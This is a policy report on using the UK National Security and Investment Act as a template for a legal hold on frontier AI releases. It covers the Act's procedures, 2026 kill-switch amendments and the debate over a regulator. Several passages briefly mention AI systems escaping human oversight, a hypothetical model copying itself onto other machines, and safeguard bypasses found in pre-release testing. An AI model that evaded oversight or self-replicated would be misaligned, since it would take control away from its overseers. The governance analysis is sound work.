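# The National Security and Investment Act as a model for holding AI releases in the UK

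## The Act and the UK's lack of power over AI releases

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 ("the Act") gives British ministers power to examine purchases that may endanger national security, and to attach conditions to them, block them or unwind them. Parliament passed it in April 2021, and it came into force on 4 January 2022. It covers the purchase of control over a company and the purchase of assets, including land, goods and intellectual property such as source code. Anyone buying control of a company in one of the listed sensitive sectors, which include artificial intelligence, must notify the government and wait for approval before completing the deal. A deal completed without approval is legally void. Other purchases need no notification, but ministers can still call them in for examination.

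The Act gives these decisions to "the Secretary of State". Officials in the Investment Security Unit receive the notifications and advise the minister. A new Prime Minister reorganised government departments in July 2026, and the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists the Unit among the functions going to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Unit still administers the Act from there, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, an article for BCS, the professional body for computing. Older descriptions of the Act that place the Unit in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, are out of date.

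### What the Act replaced

Until 2022, ministers who were worried about a takeover had to use the Enterprise Act 2002, the general law on mergers. Under that law, the Competition and Markets Authority looks at whether a merger will harm competition. A minister could intervene in this competition review by issuing a public interest intervention notice, but only on grounds that Parliament had specified, such as national security or media plurality. The Authority then investigated and reported, and the minister decided, sometimes after a second and much longer inquiry.

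It therefore used competition law's tests for when a minister could intervene. In most cases, the target had to have UK turnover above £70 million, or the merger had to give the combined business at least a quarter of the supply of some product in the UK. These tests are reasonable for addressing market power but poor for stopping a hostile state from getting hold of a technology, because a company can have important research and hardly any sales. DeepMind, the London AI company, had almost no revenue when Google bought it in 2014. To reduce this problem, ministers cut the turnover threshold to £1 million in 2018 for military and dual-use goods, computing hardware and quantum technology, and in 2020 for three more fields, including artificial intelligence.

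The government's white paper of July 2018 went further and argued for taking national security out of merger law altogether, mainly because the 2002 Act covered too few deals. A hostile buyer could take over a start-up, or buy a company's intellectual property without buying the company, and the Act would often not apply. The white paper proposed a power to intervene based on the risk a deal posed, regardless of its size. Companies would notify the government voluntarily, knowing that ministers could call in a deal that had not been notified. The Bill of November 2020 introduced a duty to notify in listed sectors.

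The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, although people often describe it as a law on foreign investment. The test is whether the acquisition creates a risk to national security, and the buyer's nationality is at most evidence of that risk. The Act covers British buyers because a hostile state could otherwise avoid it by buying through a company registered in Britain.

### Models, releases and holds

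The AI models at issue here are very large files of numbers called weights. The developer sets these numbers by training the model, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains "frontier AI" as a term for the capabilities of the very latest models under development. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so this year's frontier model will not be one for long. A statute would therefore need either a fixed test for which models count or a list that ministers keep up to date, which is how the Act deals with sensitive sectors.

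A release makes a model available to people outside the developer, and it can be hosted or open-weight. In a hosted release, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, change the safeguards, refuse customers in a given country or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy them, run the model privately and retrain it, which can remove the safeguards. The developer can take down the original download but cannot get the copies back.

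The government recognises the limits of a single country acting alone. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet as minister for AI, said that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island" (Narayan, 2026).

In this report, a hold is a legal bar on releasing a model while a public authority decides whether the developer may release it. Unlike a ban, it is temporary. It could apply automatically to every model above some threshold, or only when the authority served notice on a particular developer. It also differs from the delays that already happen, because companies chose where and when to launch and no British authority had ordered them to wait. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, cites research from the Centre for the Governance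 of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, which may be right.

Holding back a model has a security downside, because defenders use these systems too. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament also dated 12 October, Narayan (2026) reported on two pilots in which officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 government departments. A hold need not have stopped that work, since an authority could let public bodies use a model while keeping it from general sale. It would be harder to make the same allowance for every hospital supplier and software firm with code to fix.

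### What British authorities can do about a release

The UK government can do very little before an AI model is released. Its expertise is in the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, who test what the most advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work. In July 2026, the Prime Minister abolished AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. The same reshuffle moved the Investment Security Unit out of the Cabinet Office, so the officials who know how to run a statutory hold work for a different department from those who know how to test a model.

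AISI tests models before release because developers let it. Ministers created it by administrative decision, and no Act of Parliament entitles it to demand a model or to stop a launch. In the October statement, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks "working closely with the labs and the US government" to retain pre-release access for AISI, with talks at a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. The effort succeeded, and AISI was evaluating the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a regulator with a right of access would not need a minister to negotiate for it, and the word "retain" suggests that access had been in doubt.

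If AISI found something alarming, it could tell the developer and ministers, but neither AISI nor ministers could order the developer to wait. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the press release that accompanied the speech, Narayan tells companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Such an appeal to the developer's own judgement was about as far as a minister could go at the time.

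Other regulators have powers that affect AI products. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that breaches the Online Safety Act. These powers depend on a breach of a specific duty, usually by a service that is already running. They do not make any regulator responsible for deciding, before launch, whether a model is too good at breaking into computer networks to release to the public.

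This arrangement resembles the scheme in the 2018 white paper, under which companies would also have come forward voluntarily. But a company that kept quiet under that scheme would have risked a call-in, while a developer that declines to show AISI its next model risks some bad publicity and a cooler relationship with the government.

### The October 2026 amendment

The UK has come closest to changing this position with a clause that the government added to its plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The Bill updates the rules that require providers of essential services, such as energy, drinking water and health care, to protect their computer systems. It also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to those services and impose security duties on them. Most of the Bill is not about AI. It had its second reading in the Commons on 6 January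 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, 2026) and had reached the House of Lords by October.

On 12 October the government was still only considering changes. Narayan spoke of finding ways to identify and report near misses, and of making sure that organisations learned from AI incidents, including "loss of control", where an autonomous system escapes human oversight. The amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and to stop them from happening again.

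Smith reads the same clause much more broadly. On this reading, ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those who refuse. The two accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance. A government that wants to know why an AI system caused an incident will need information from the company that built it, and powers to inspect and test are the obvious way to get it. Smith opposes the clause and has good reason to describe it as broadly as possible, but if this reading is even roughly right, this would be the first British law under which a frontier developer could not simply decline to have its model tested.

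The clause reaches developers indirectly. In Smith's example, an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, and the model and its developer could then both come within the Bill as a critical supplier. Coverage would depend on who relies on the model, and nobody relies on a model before its release. A large developer might still come within scope because essential services already rely on its earlier models, and the duties might then extend to its next one. But the clause would miss a developer with a dangerous first product and no customers in critical infrastructure.

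The powers that Smith lists do not include a power to delay a launch. Compulsory testing could slow a release if the rules required a developer to finish the tests first. Ministers would decide this in secondary legislation, the detailed rules they make later under powers in an Act. Telecompaper reports that this legislation will follow, along with an industry consultation. Even if testing had to come first, the requirement might cover only supply to essential services, leaving the developer free to offer the model to everyone else.

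The amendment came late in the Bill's passage. Smith, writing on 24 October, described this as the last substantive stage for amendments and expected the following Monday to be the only real opportunity to scrutinise the clause. Because the Bill started in the Commons, MPs have to agree to whatever the Lords change before it can become law. Even after that, a clause of this type places few duties on developers until ministers have consulted and made the regulations. It therefore did not give the UK a working power over releases in December 2026, and on the published descriptions it was not meant to. (The Labour MP Alex Sobel had wanted something stronger, an emergency power to shut down data centres and the AI systems in them, the text of which is in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*.)

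### The question

The UK can make the buyer of an AI company wait for permission, but it cannot make the company wait before releasing a model. Nobody seems to have proposed copying the Act to fix this, so the case for or against doing so has to come from the Act's text and record, and from what people have proposed for AI releases on other grounds. The Act contains most of what a hold would need, including a duty to notify, a bar on going ahead in the meantime, deadlines for the government and a minister who decides. But Parliament designed all of it for transactions. A purchase has a buyer and a seller, a completion date that lawyers can move, and a transfer of ownership that can be void in law, whereas a release may be one company making a file available to the whole world. The question is which parts of a law about buying companies would still work in a law about releasing models.

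## How the Act suspends, reviews and blocks a deal

The Act applies to changes of control, which section 5 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* calls "trigger events". A trigger event occurs when a person gains control of a qualifying asset or a qualifying entity. Almost any organisation with a connection to the UK is a qualifying entity. If nobody is gaining control of such an entity or asset, the minister cannot intervene under the Act, however dangerous a company's technology may be. The rest of the procedure depends on how much control the buyer gains and what the company does.

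### How much control counts

Under section 8, a buyer can gain control of a company in four ways. Its shareholding can rise above 25%, rise above 50%, or reach 75%. Its share of the votes can cross the same thresholds. It can acquire votes that let it pass or block some class of resolution governing the company's affairs. Or it can gain the ability "materially to influence" the company's policy.

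The percentages match the voting majorities in British company law. Shareholders pass ordinary resolutions by a simple majority, but they need 75% for special resolutions, which cover steps such as changing the company's constitution. An investor with more than 25% of the votes can therefore block a special resolution on its own. One with more than 50% can pass an ordinary resolution, and one with 75% can pass either kind.

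A purchase counts if it takes the buyer's stake past a threshold, so a buyer can add a large stake between two thresholds without triggering the Act. The government's guidance, *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, gives the example of an investor who goes from 20% of a company to 30%, then to 40%, then to 55%. The purchases that reach 30% and 55% count, and the one that reaches 40% usually does not.

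The rule on resolutions deals with companies with unusual voting arrangements. In an example from the guidance, an investor with 20% of the votes gains control by acquiring a special share that lets it pass ordinary resolutions alone. A veto held only by contract does not count under this rule because it is not a voting right. This is a significant gap for AI start-ups, since early-stage investors often negotiate such vetoes.

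Material influence is the loosest of the four tests, and it can cover some of those investors. Officials look at whether the investor can steer the company's strategy, an idea they take from competition law. An investor with 20% might have material influence if it is the largest shareholder and the others tend to defer to its expertise. A right to appoint directors or a set of contractual vetoes can also be enough.

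These tests also apply to shares held through other companies. If a buyer takes 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second company, and the second company owns 26% of an AI developer, Schedule 1 treats the buyer as acquiring the 26% directly. Buying a holding company in an unrelated business can therefore need approval.

### When the buyer must notify

A buyer must notify the government when a purchase meets two conditions in section 6. First, the company being bought must carry on activities in the UK that ministers have specified in regulations, which cover 17 sectors including artificial intelligence. Second, the buyer must gain control through shares, votes or the power to pass or block resolutions. Buyers of assets have no duty to notify, and neither do investors who gain only material influence over a company, even a leading AI developer. Ministers can change the specified activities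 through new regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve.

A purchase that meets both conditions is a notifiable acquisition, and section 14 requires the buyer to notify the minister before gaining control. If the buyer completes without approval, the acquisition is void under section 13 and the buyer commits an offence under section 32. Lawyers say that such a notification has suspensive effect, meaning the deal has to wait automatically, without a minister's decision. Harmless deals have to wait too. In the year to March 2026, the government cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026).

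The bar applies only to completing the deal. While they wait, the parties can keep negotiating, arrange finance and sign a contract that depends on approval. A similar hold on AI models would bar release, and the developer could keep training and testing in the meantime.

The government plans to exempt certain internal reorganisations and the appointment of liquidators from the duty to notify, as the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) explains. At present a group may need approval to move an AI subsidiary from one of its companies to another, even though the ultimate owner stays the same. The government also plans to extend the duty to water companies and to give semiconductors and critical minerals their own categories. Its announcement, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, says the current rules will stay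 in force until new regulations take effect. Those regulations were still to come in late September 2026, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary by Dan Spacie for the defence think tank RUSI.

### Calling in a deal

The minister can also call in a deal, which means opening an in-depth examination by giving the parties a call-in notice. This power, in section 1, covers all four kinds of control over a company in any sector, as well as control over assets. The minister must reasonably suspect that a trigger event has happened, is in progress or is in contemplation, and that it may create a risk to national security. The minister can therefore call in a planned deal well before completion. Signing heads of terms, the outline agreement that often comes before a contract, is likely to be enough.

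The minister uses the same power to send a notified deal to full examination. If a deal is not notifiable, the parties can submit a voluntary notice under section 18 to find out whether the minister wants to examine it. The seller or the target company can submit this notice, whereas a mandatory notice has to come from the buyer. The parties can complete the deal while they wait for an answer, at the risk that the minister will later unwind it.

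Under section 2, the minister must give a call-in notice for a completed deal within six months of becoming aware of it and within five years of its completion. The five-year limit does not apply to a notifiable acquisition that the buyer completed without approval, but the minister must still act within six months of finding out about it. Neither limit applies to a deal that has yet to happen, and the minister cannot call in a deal that took place before 12 November 2020.

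The minister can give only one call-in notice for each trigger event. A clearance stands unless false or misleading information materially affected the decision, in which case section 22 allows a new call-in within six months of the discovery. This protects buyers if the government later changes its mind. Copying this rule for AI models would be risky, because users often find abilities in a model that its testers missed, and by then the authority would have used its only chance to examine it.

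Under section 3, ministers must publish a statement in advance explaining how they expect to use the call-in power. They must review it at least every five years, and either House can reject it within 40 days. The current statement dates from May 2024. Ministers must take it into account before calling in a deal, but it does not limit the power, so a deal that looks safe under the statement can still be called in.

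Ministers have used the power on a steady share of notified deals. They called in 4.4% of the notifications they reviewed in 2023–24, 4.5% in 2024–25 and 4.4% in 2025–26, by RUSI's account, while the number reviewed rose from 847 to 1,220. British buyers were involved in 52% of the call-ins in 2025–26, Chinese buyers in 30% and American buyers in 23%. (These add up to more than 100% because a deal can have buyers from several countries.)

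### The clocks

Section 14 requires the minister to accept or reject a notice "as soon as reasonably practicable" after receiving it. The government aims to decide within five working days, but the Act sets no fixed limit. Officials can reject a notice that uses the wrong form or contains too little information to decide whether to call in the deal, and they must give reasons. The next statutory period starts only when they accept the notice, so the time a buyer loses by submitting a poor one does not count towards the statutory deadlines.

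A buyer can also notify too early. Under the guidance, the buyer should have a good-faith intention to proceed, which it might show through heads of terms, financing or board discussions. If the terms change after clearance, the new version may count as a separate trigger event and need its own notification. Developers would often face this problem under a hold, because many keep altering a model until shortly before launch.

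The review period lasts up to 30 working days, starting on the day the government tells the buyer it has accepted the notice. The Investment Security Unit checks the parties and consults other departments, such as the Ministry of Defence for defence cases. By the end of the period, the minister must either clear the deal or call it in. Officials can demand documents with an information notice or summon people with an attendance notice, but neither pauses the review period at this stage.

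If the minister calls the deal in, the assessment period begins on the day the buyer receives the call-in notice. It lasts 30 working days, and the minister can extend it by another 45. Any further extension is a "voluntary period", which can be any length but needs the buyer's written agreement. Buyers have some reason to agree, since a minister who has to decide at once may prefer to block the deal. The government often uses the extra time to work out conditions under which it could allow the deal.

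The legal test becomes stricter as the delay grows. To call in a deal, the minister need only reasonably suspect that it may create a risk. To add the 45 days under section 23, the minister must reasonably believe that a risk has arisen or would arise. For a voluntary period, the minister must be satisfied of this on the balance of probabilities, which is also the standard for blocking the deal. This graduated test would be one of the better features to copy in a hold on AI releases. An authority that has just received a model will rarely know enough to meet a high standard of proof, but it should have to meet one before it delays a launch for long.

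Information and attendance notices stop the clock during the assessment period. Under section 24, the days stop counting when the minister tells the parties about the notice, and start again after the minister confirms either that the recipient has complied or that the time for complying has passed. The guidance describes an information notice as pausing the clock until the government is satisfied with the answers, but the Act also lets the clock restart after the deadline, so a recipient cannot stop it indefinitely by refusing to reply. The recipient may be someone other than the buyer, such as a supplier, so a notice to a third party can delay the whole deal, and the parties should not expect to learn who received it.

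Without pauses or voluntary extensions, the review and assessment periods add up to 105 working days, or 21 weeks plus any holidays. The minister can clear a deal at any point before then. A bank holiday in any part of the UK does not count as a working day, so a Scottish holiday extends the timetable for a deal in London.

### If the minister misses a deadline

Unlike some approval systems, the Act does not treat a missed deadline as approval. Section 14 requires the minister to clear a notified deal or call it in before the review period ends, and section 26 requires the minister to decide before the assessment period ends. Section 13 lists the ways the minister can approve a notifiable acquisition, and all of them require the minister to act. If the minister misses a deadline, the buyer must therefore keep waiting, and can ask a court to review the failure to decide.

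On a literal reading of the Act, a minister who lets the assessment period run out can no longer block the deal or attach conditions to it, and can only clear it late. This is because section 26 allows a final order only "during the assessment period", and the minister cannot call in the same deal twice. If the deal was not notifiable and no interim order is in force, the buyer does not need clearance and can go ahead. The effect of missing the review deadline is less clear, because the Act does not specify whether a late call-in notice would be valid.

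Anyone drafting a hold would have to decide what happens to a model when the regulator misses a deadline. If the hold continues, an overstretched regulator cannot let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline, but it can delay a harmless one indefinitely.

### Interim orders

The bar on completion does not stop the buyer's staff from visiting the company's laboratories, reading its source code or starting to merge the two businesses before the deal completes. Deals that are not notifiable have no such bar. Interim orders address both problems. Under section 25, the minister can make one during the assessment period if the minister reasonably considers it necessary and proportionate for preventing, reversing or mitigating "pre-emptive action", which means any action that might prejudice the minister's work on the case.

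An interim order can forbid the parties to complete the deal or require them to reverse any integration that has begun, according to the Explanatory Notes to the Act. It can also prevent the transfer of assets. The minister does not have to show that the deal is a risk, only that the order is needed to preserve the government's options while officials assess it. The order ends when the minister clears the deal or a final order takes effect, or sooner if the minister revokes it or it has an earlier end date. The end of the assessment period is not one of these events, so an interim order without an end date appears to remain in force if the minister misses the deadline.

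The minister cannot make an interim order during the review period, but can call in a worrying deal early and make the order at the same time. For AI releases, the interim order is the closest thing in the Act to a hold on a single developer. With a similar power, an authority that had good reason to worry about a model could stop the launch immediately and do most of its investigating afterwards.

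### Final orders

The examination ends with either a final notification, which clears the deal, or a final order. To make a final order under section 26, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the parties have completed, are carrying out or are planning a trigger event, and that it has created or would create a risk to national security. The minister must also reasonably consider the order's provisions necessary and proportionate to prevent, remedy or mitigate that risk.

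"On the balance of probabilities" means that a risk must be more likely than not to exist. This is much easier to establish than that harm will follow. Suppose officials think there is a one in ten chance that a buyer would pass a company's research to a hostile state. The minister can be sure that this risk exists and still think the harm will probably never happen. The size of the risk then affects what is proportionate, since a small chance of modest harm would hardly justify blocking a deal. The same wording would suit frontier models well, because the worst outcomes may be unlikely for any one release.

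Before making a final order, the minister must consider any representations. The government may write to the parties with the conditions it is considering, and they can argue that those conditions are unworkable or propose others. They may have to do this without knowing exactly what the security risk is, since officials cannot always describe it in detail.

The order can require people to take or avoid particular actions, and it can appoint someone to run or supervise an activity. In 2025, for example, ministers made the purchase of Oxford Nanoscience conditional on the continued manufacture and supply of products from the UK, according to RUSI. The most severe orders can block a deal or require the buyer to sell what it has bought.

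Ministers rarely block deals. They made nine final orders in 2025–26, and only one prohibited a deal, the purchase of assets from Versarien plc by a Chinese-backed venture. They blocked one deal in 2024–25, none in 2023–24 and five in 2022–23. The parties had no duty to notify the Versarien deal because it was for assets, so mandatory notification alone could have missed it. The figures may understate the Act's effect, since parties can withdraw from a deal at any stage and the minister then makes no final order.

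The government does not routinely announce call-ins or interim orders, but it must publish a notice of every final order with a summary of the reasons. It can leave out material that would harm security or someone's commercial interests. A final order lasts until its end date or until the minister revokes it, and the minister must keep it under review. Section 30 lets the minister give a business financial help after a final order, with the Treasury's consent, though the government expects to do so very rarely.

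### An example: 30% of an AI developer

Suppose an investment fund with no stake in a British AI developer agrees to buy 30% of its shares. The developer's work falls within the activities ministers have specified, and the purchase takes the fund's stake past 25%, so the fund must notify the government. The fund's main backer also owns an AI company in a country the government regards as hostile. The dates are invented and assume that the 2027 bank holidays fall on their usual days.

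| Date in 2027 | Step | Section of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | The fund submits a mandatory notice. | 14 |
| 14 June | The Unit accepts the notice, and the review period begins. | 14 |
| 26 July | On the last day of the review period, the minister calls in the deal and makes an interim order. | 1, 25 |
| 9 August | The minister sends the developer an information notice and tells the parties, which stops the clock. | 19, 24 |
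| 20 August | The minister confirms that the developer has complied. The clock restarts on the next working day. | 24 |
| 21 September | On the last day of the initial 30, the minister extends the assessment by 45 working days. | 23 |
| 12 November | The minister makes a final order with conditions. | 26 |
| 23 November | The extended assessment period would have ended. | 23 |

The review period takes six weeks and a day because 12 July is a bank holiday in Northern Ireland. The information notice then adds ten working days, and holidays on 2 August in Scotland and 30 August in the rest of the UK add one day each.

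By July, officials suspect that the backer wants the developer's model weights for its own company. The fund already cannot complete the deal, so the interim order restricts access by forbidding the developer to show its weights or source code to the fund's staff. In August, officials learn from the developer's answers that the draft investment agreement would let the fund send engineers to work alongside the developer's researchers. The September extension requires the minister to reasonably believe that the deal would create a risk, and this term gives grounds for that belief.

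In November the minister is satisfied that the risk is real but considers that conditions can deal with it. The final order lets the fund buy its 30%, but bars the fund and its backer from the weights, the code and the research offices. It also appoints an independent monitor to check that the developer complies. If these conditions are enough, blocking the purchase would be hard to justify as necessary. The fund can now lawfully complete the purchase, a little over five months after it notified. If it completed in breach of the order, the purchase would be void, as it would be without the minister's approval.

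### The same purchase without a duty to notify

Now suppose the developer's work falls outside the specified activities and everything else stays the same. The fund still gains control when it reaches 30%, so the minister can call in the deal. But the fund does not have to tell anyone. It can complete the purchase on 7 June, and the purchase is valid.

A cautious fund might submit a voluntary notice that day instead. The timetable in the table would still apply, but the fund could complete the deal at any time before the call-in on 26 July, and afterwards unless an interim order stopped it. If the fund had not yet completed, the interim order would have to forbid completion as well as access to the weights. If the fund had already completed, the order might stop it from using its votes or sending in its engineers.

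If the fund completes the purchase on 7 June 2027 without telling the government, the deadline for a call-in notice depends on when the minister finds out. If the minister learns of the deal on 4 October 2027, the deadline is 3 April 2028. If the minister doesn't learn of it until May 2032, the deadline is 6 June 2032, when the five-year limit expires. After that, the minister can't call in the deal unless the fund has misled the government. The five-year limit would not apply if the purchase were notifiable.

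Once the minister calls in the deal, the assessment period and the test for a final order are the same as before. The minister could impose the conditions from the first version of the example or make the fund sell its shares. But by then the fund's engineers might have spent months with the developer's researchers, and its backer might already have a copy of the weights.

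## Three views on a power to hold AI releases

British politicians argued through much of 2026 about whether the state should be able to stop an AI model. Some MPs and peers wanted to let ministers shut down dangerous systems on security grounds. Others wanted a regulator that could refuse approval to high-risk systems. The government opposed a new law, mainly because the leading developers are abroad and might respond by keeping their models out of Britain. These camps overlap, since the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who proposed the shutdown power, also chairs the committee that asked for the regulator.

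### A power for ministers to stop dangerous AI

Sobel made the case for a shutdown power in the Commons on 2 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Sobel argued that data centres are now part of Britain's critical infrastructure, yet the government cannot "pull the plug" on one when an AI system inside it becomes dangerous. The threats Sobel had in mind were AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. The power would be a last resort, but ministers could use it before any damage occurred if they had "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong".

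Sobel put this into a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under the text that ControlAI published, ministers could make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would not have held these powers until ministers made the regulations. Computer Weekly described the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked on the amendment with Sobel and reported in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The amendment also defined superintelligence by what a system could do without human help, such as compromising national security and escaping oversight.

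The Bill went through its remaining Commons stages on 16 June, and Sobel's clause does not seem to have passed. After the Bill reached the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power, which would have been unnecessary if Sobel's clause had passed. His proposal does not seem to have passed either. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as a gap in British law.

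Clement-Jones called the power to switch off a data centre a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The power was one of several changes Clement-Jones proposed to the Bill. Another, proposed with Baroness Kidron, would have added "an AI product or service" to the Bill's definition of a digital service. UK Parliament lists this as a probing amendment, meant mainly to make the minister explain the Bill's scope. A further amendment from Clement-Jones, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, would have stopped ministers from using regulations to change how Parliament scrutinises a code of practice under the Bill.

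ControlAI has backed new bills as well as these amendments, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Sobel has since proposed banning superintelligent AI. Pinsent Masons quotes Sobel telling MPs that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and that one built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Such a ban would leave officials little to review, since no safety evidence from the developer would make the system lawful.

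### The Lords exchange of 16 June

On the day the Commons finished with the Bill, a peer asked the government to give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent model launches. The exchange, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concerned Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. AISI had tested both before release. According to the peer, it had found ways around their safeguards, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The peer asked the minister to accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient at this level of capability".

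The minister replied, without answering yes or no, that AISI had tested the models and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators. She added that basic security measures often make a new model's abilities less effective, and that regulators are best placed to judge the risks in their own sectors.

This is a reasonable answer about hacking, since companies with a few weeks' warning can fix their software before attackers get the model. But it does not address the peer's own example, because no software update can protect people from a poison or a pathogen. For that kind of risk, advance warning is useful mainly if someone can act on it before release.

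The American government had just restricted two Anthropic models after their release. One peer said that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off both models for anyone who was not a US citizen. Another understood that the administration had used existing legislation to act because of security flaws, and a third referred to an export control. The minister confirmed that the models were unavailable worldwide, so British users had lost access because of an American decision. British testers had examined both models a few weeks earlier but had no power to delay either one.

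### Why a shutdown is different from a hold

A shutdown power and a hold would apply at different times and to different things. Suppose an American company plans to offer British customers a model that can break into hospital networks, running it from a data centre in Virginia. British ministers could not stop the launch with Sobel's shutdown power, because there would be nothing in Britain to switch off, but they could delay it with a hold.

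Now suppose that a developer is training a model in a British data centre, and the model starts copying itself onto other machines. The developer has no plans to release it. A hold on releases would be useless here, while an order to shut down the data centre might end the problem. Sobel's worry about the development of superintelligence is of this kind, so a hold could not replace the power that Sobel wanted. (The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training and on use inside the developer as a separate gap.)

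The difference is larger for open-weight models. Even if ministers closed every data centre in Britain after a model was published, copies would still be running elsewhere, so only a decision before publication would help.

A mistaken shutdown would also do much more harm than a mistaken hold. Shutting down a large data centre could cut off software used by banks, hospitals and thousands of other customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous system, while a hold would delay one product. Ministers could therefore justify a hold on much weaker evidence than a shutdown, just as the Act lets them call in a deal on reasonable suspicion.

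### The security case for copying the Act

Someone who shares Sobel's and Clement-Jones's concern about security, and who wants the government to step in before an emergency, could make a good case for copying the design of the National Security and Investment Act. Neither of them appears to have proposed this.

The case would start with a short list of models whose developers must notify the government and wait for clearance. In a written question from January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MP asks what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI judged that the model posed a serious risk of helping users to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A statute could list models with that ability, along with models that can break into well-defended networks unaided. Developers would need to know in advance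 whether their models were on the list, so the legal trigger might be a score on a specified test or the amount of computing power used in training. Only a handful of companies would have to notify the government, and a firm that builds a booking system on somebody else's model would have no such duty.

Any such list will miss some risky models. A small laboratory might build a specialised biology model far below the computing threshold, or a developer might give an old model new tools that make it much more dangerous. Ministers would therefore have a reserve power to call in any model that they reasonably suspected of creating a risk. The Act's record supports having both the list and the reserve power, because nobody had a duty to notify the one deal that ministers blocked in 2025–26, the Versarien sale.

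Ministers also have access to intelligence. A test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but the security services may know that a particular group is trying to make one. The head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack planning and biological weapons. An independent regulator could receive secret briefings too, but ministers and their officials already work with this material every day, and the Act lets them leave it out of the reasons they publish.

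Finally, whoever decides whether to hold back a major model has to look beyond its test results and weigh the risk of an attack against the cost to British businesses and the effect on relations with Washington. A minister who gets this wrong has to face MPs, and the government can lose an election over it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly said that decisions about risk in general "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

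The arguments from secrecy and from accountability conflict, because MPs cannot easily judge whether secret intelligence justified a minister's decision to hold a model's release.

### The case for a statutory regulator

People who want a regulator tend to start from harms that are already happening. The Joint Committee on Human Rights drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions for its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its MPs and peers heard about sexualised deepfake images of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

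The committee argued that the usual remedies work badly here. In most areas of law, someone who suffers harm can complain or sue, and that threat makes companies careful. But people often do not know that an AI system played a part in a decision about them. Even when they do, they may be unable to find out why it produced its result, and the developer may have passed its liability by contract to the employer or public body that uses the system. If people cannot get redress afterwards, the law has to do more to prevent harm beforehand, and it has to apply to developers as well as their customers.

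Existing regulators have no power to do this. Computer Weekly reports that the committee showed a strong interest in a dedicated AI regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, compared AI with pharmaceuticals, another large industry that does enormous good and can do great damage. She said no developed country would dream of managing without a specific medicines regulator.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the committee's 20 recommendations. The central one is an AI Bill that would sort systems by risk. Tools for shopping or planning a party would carry light duties. Systems "posing a high risk of causing harm to human rights" would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, and everyone in the supply chain would have to check for risks. The committee would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques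 and software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including any that could evade human control.

A single independent body would enforce all this. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that it would set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions, and Rijo adds that it could take systems off the market. The committee wanted broad principles in the statute and the details in codes, because a regulator can revise a code much faster than Parliament can amend an Act.

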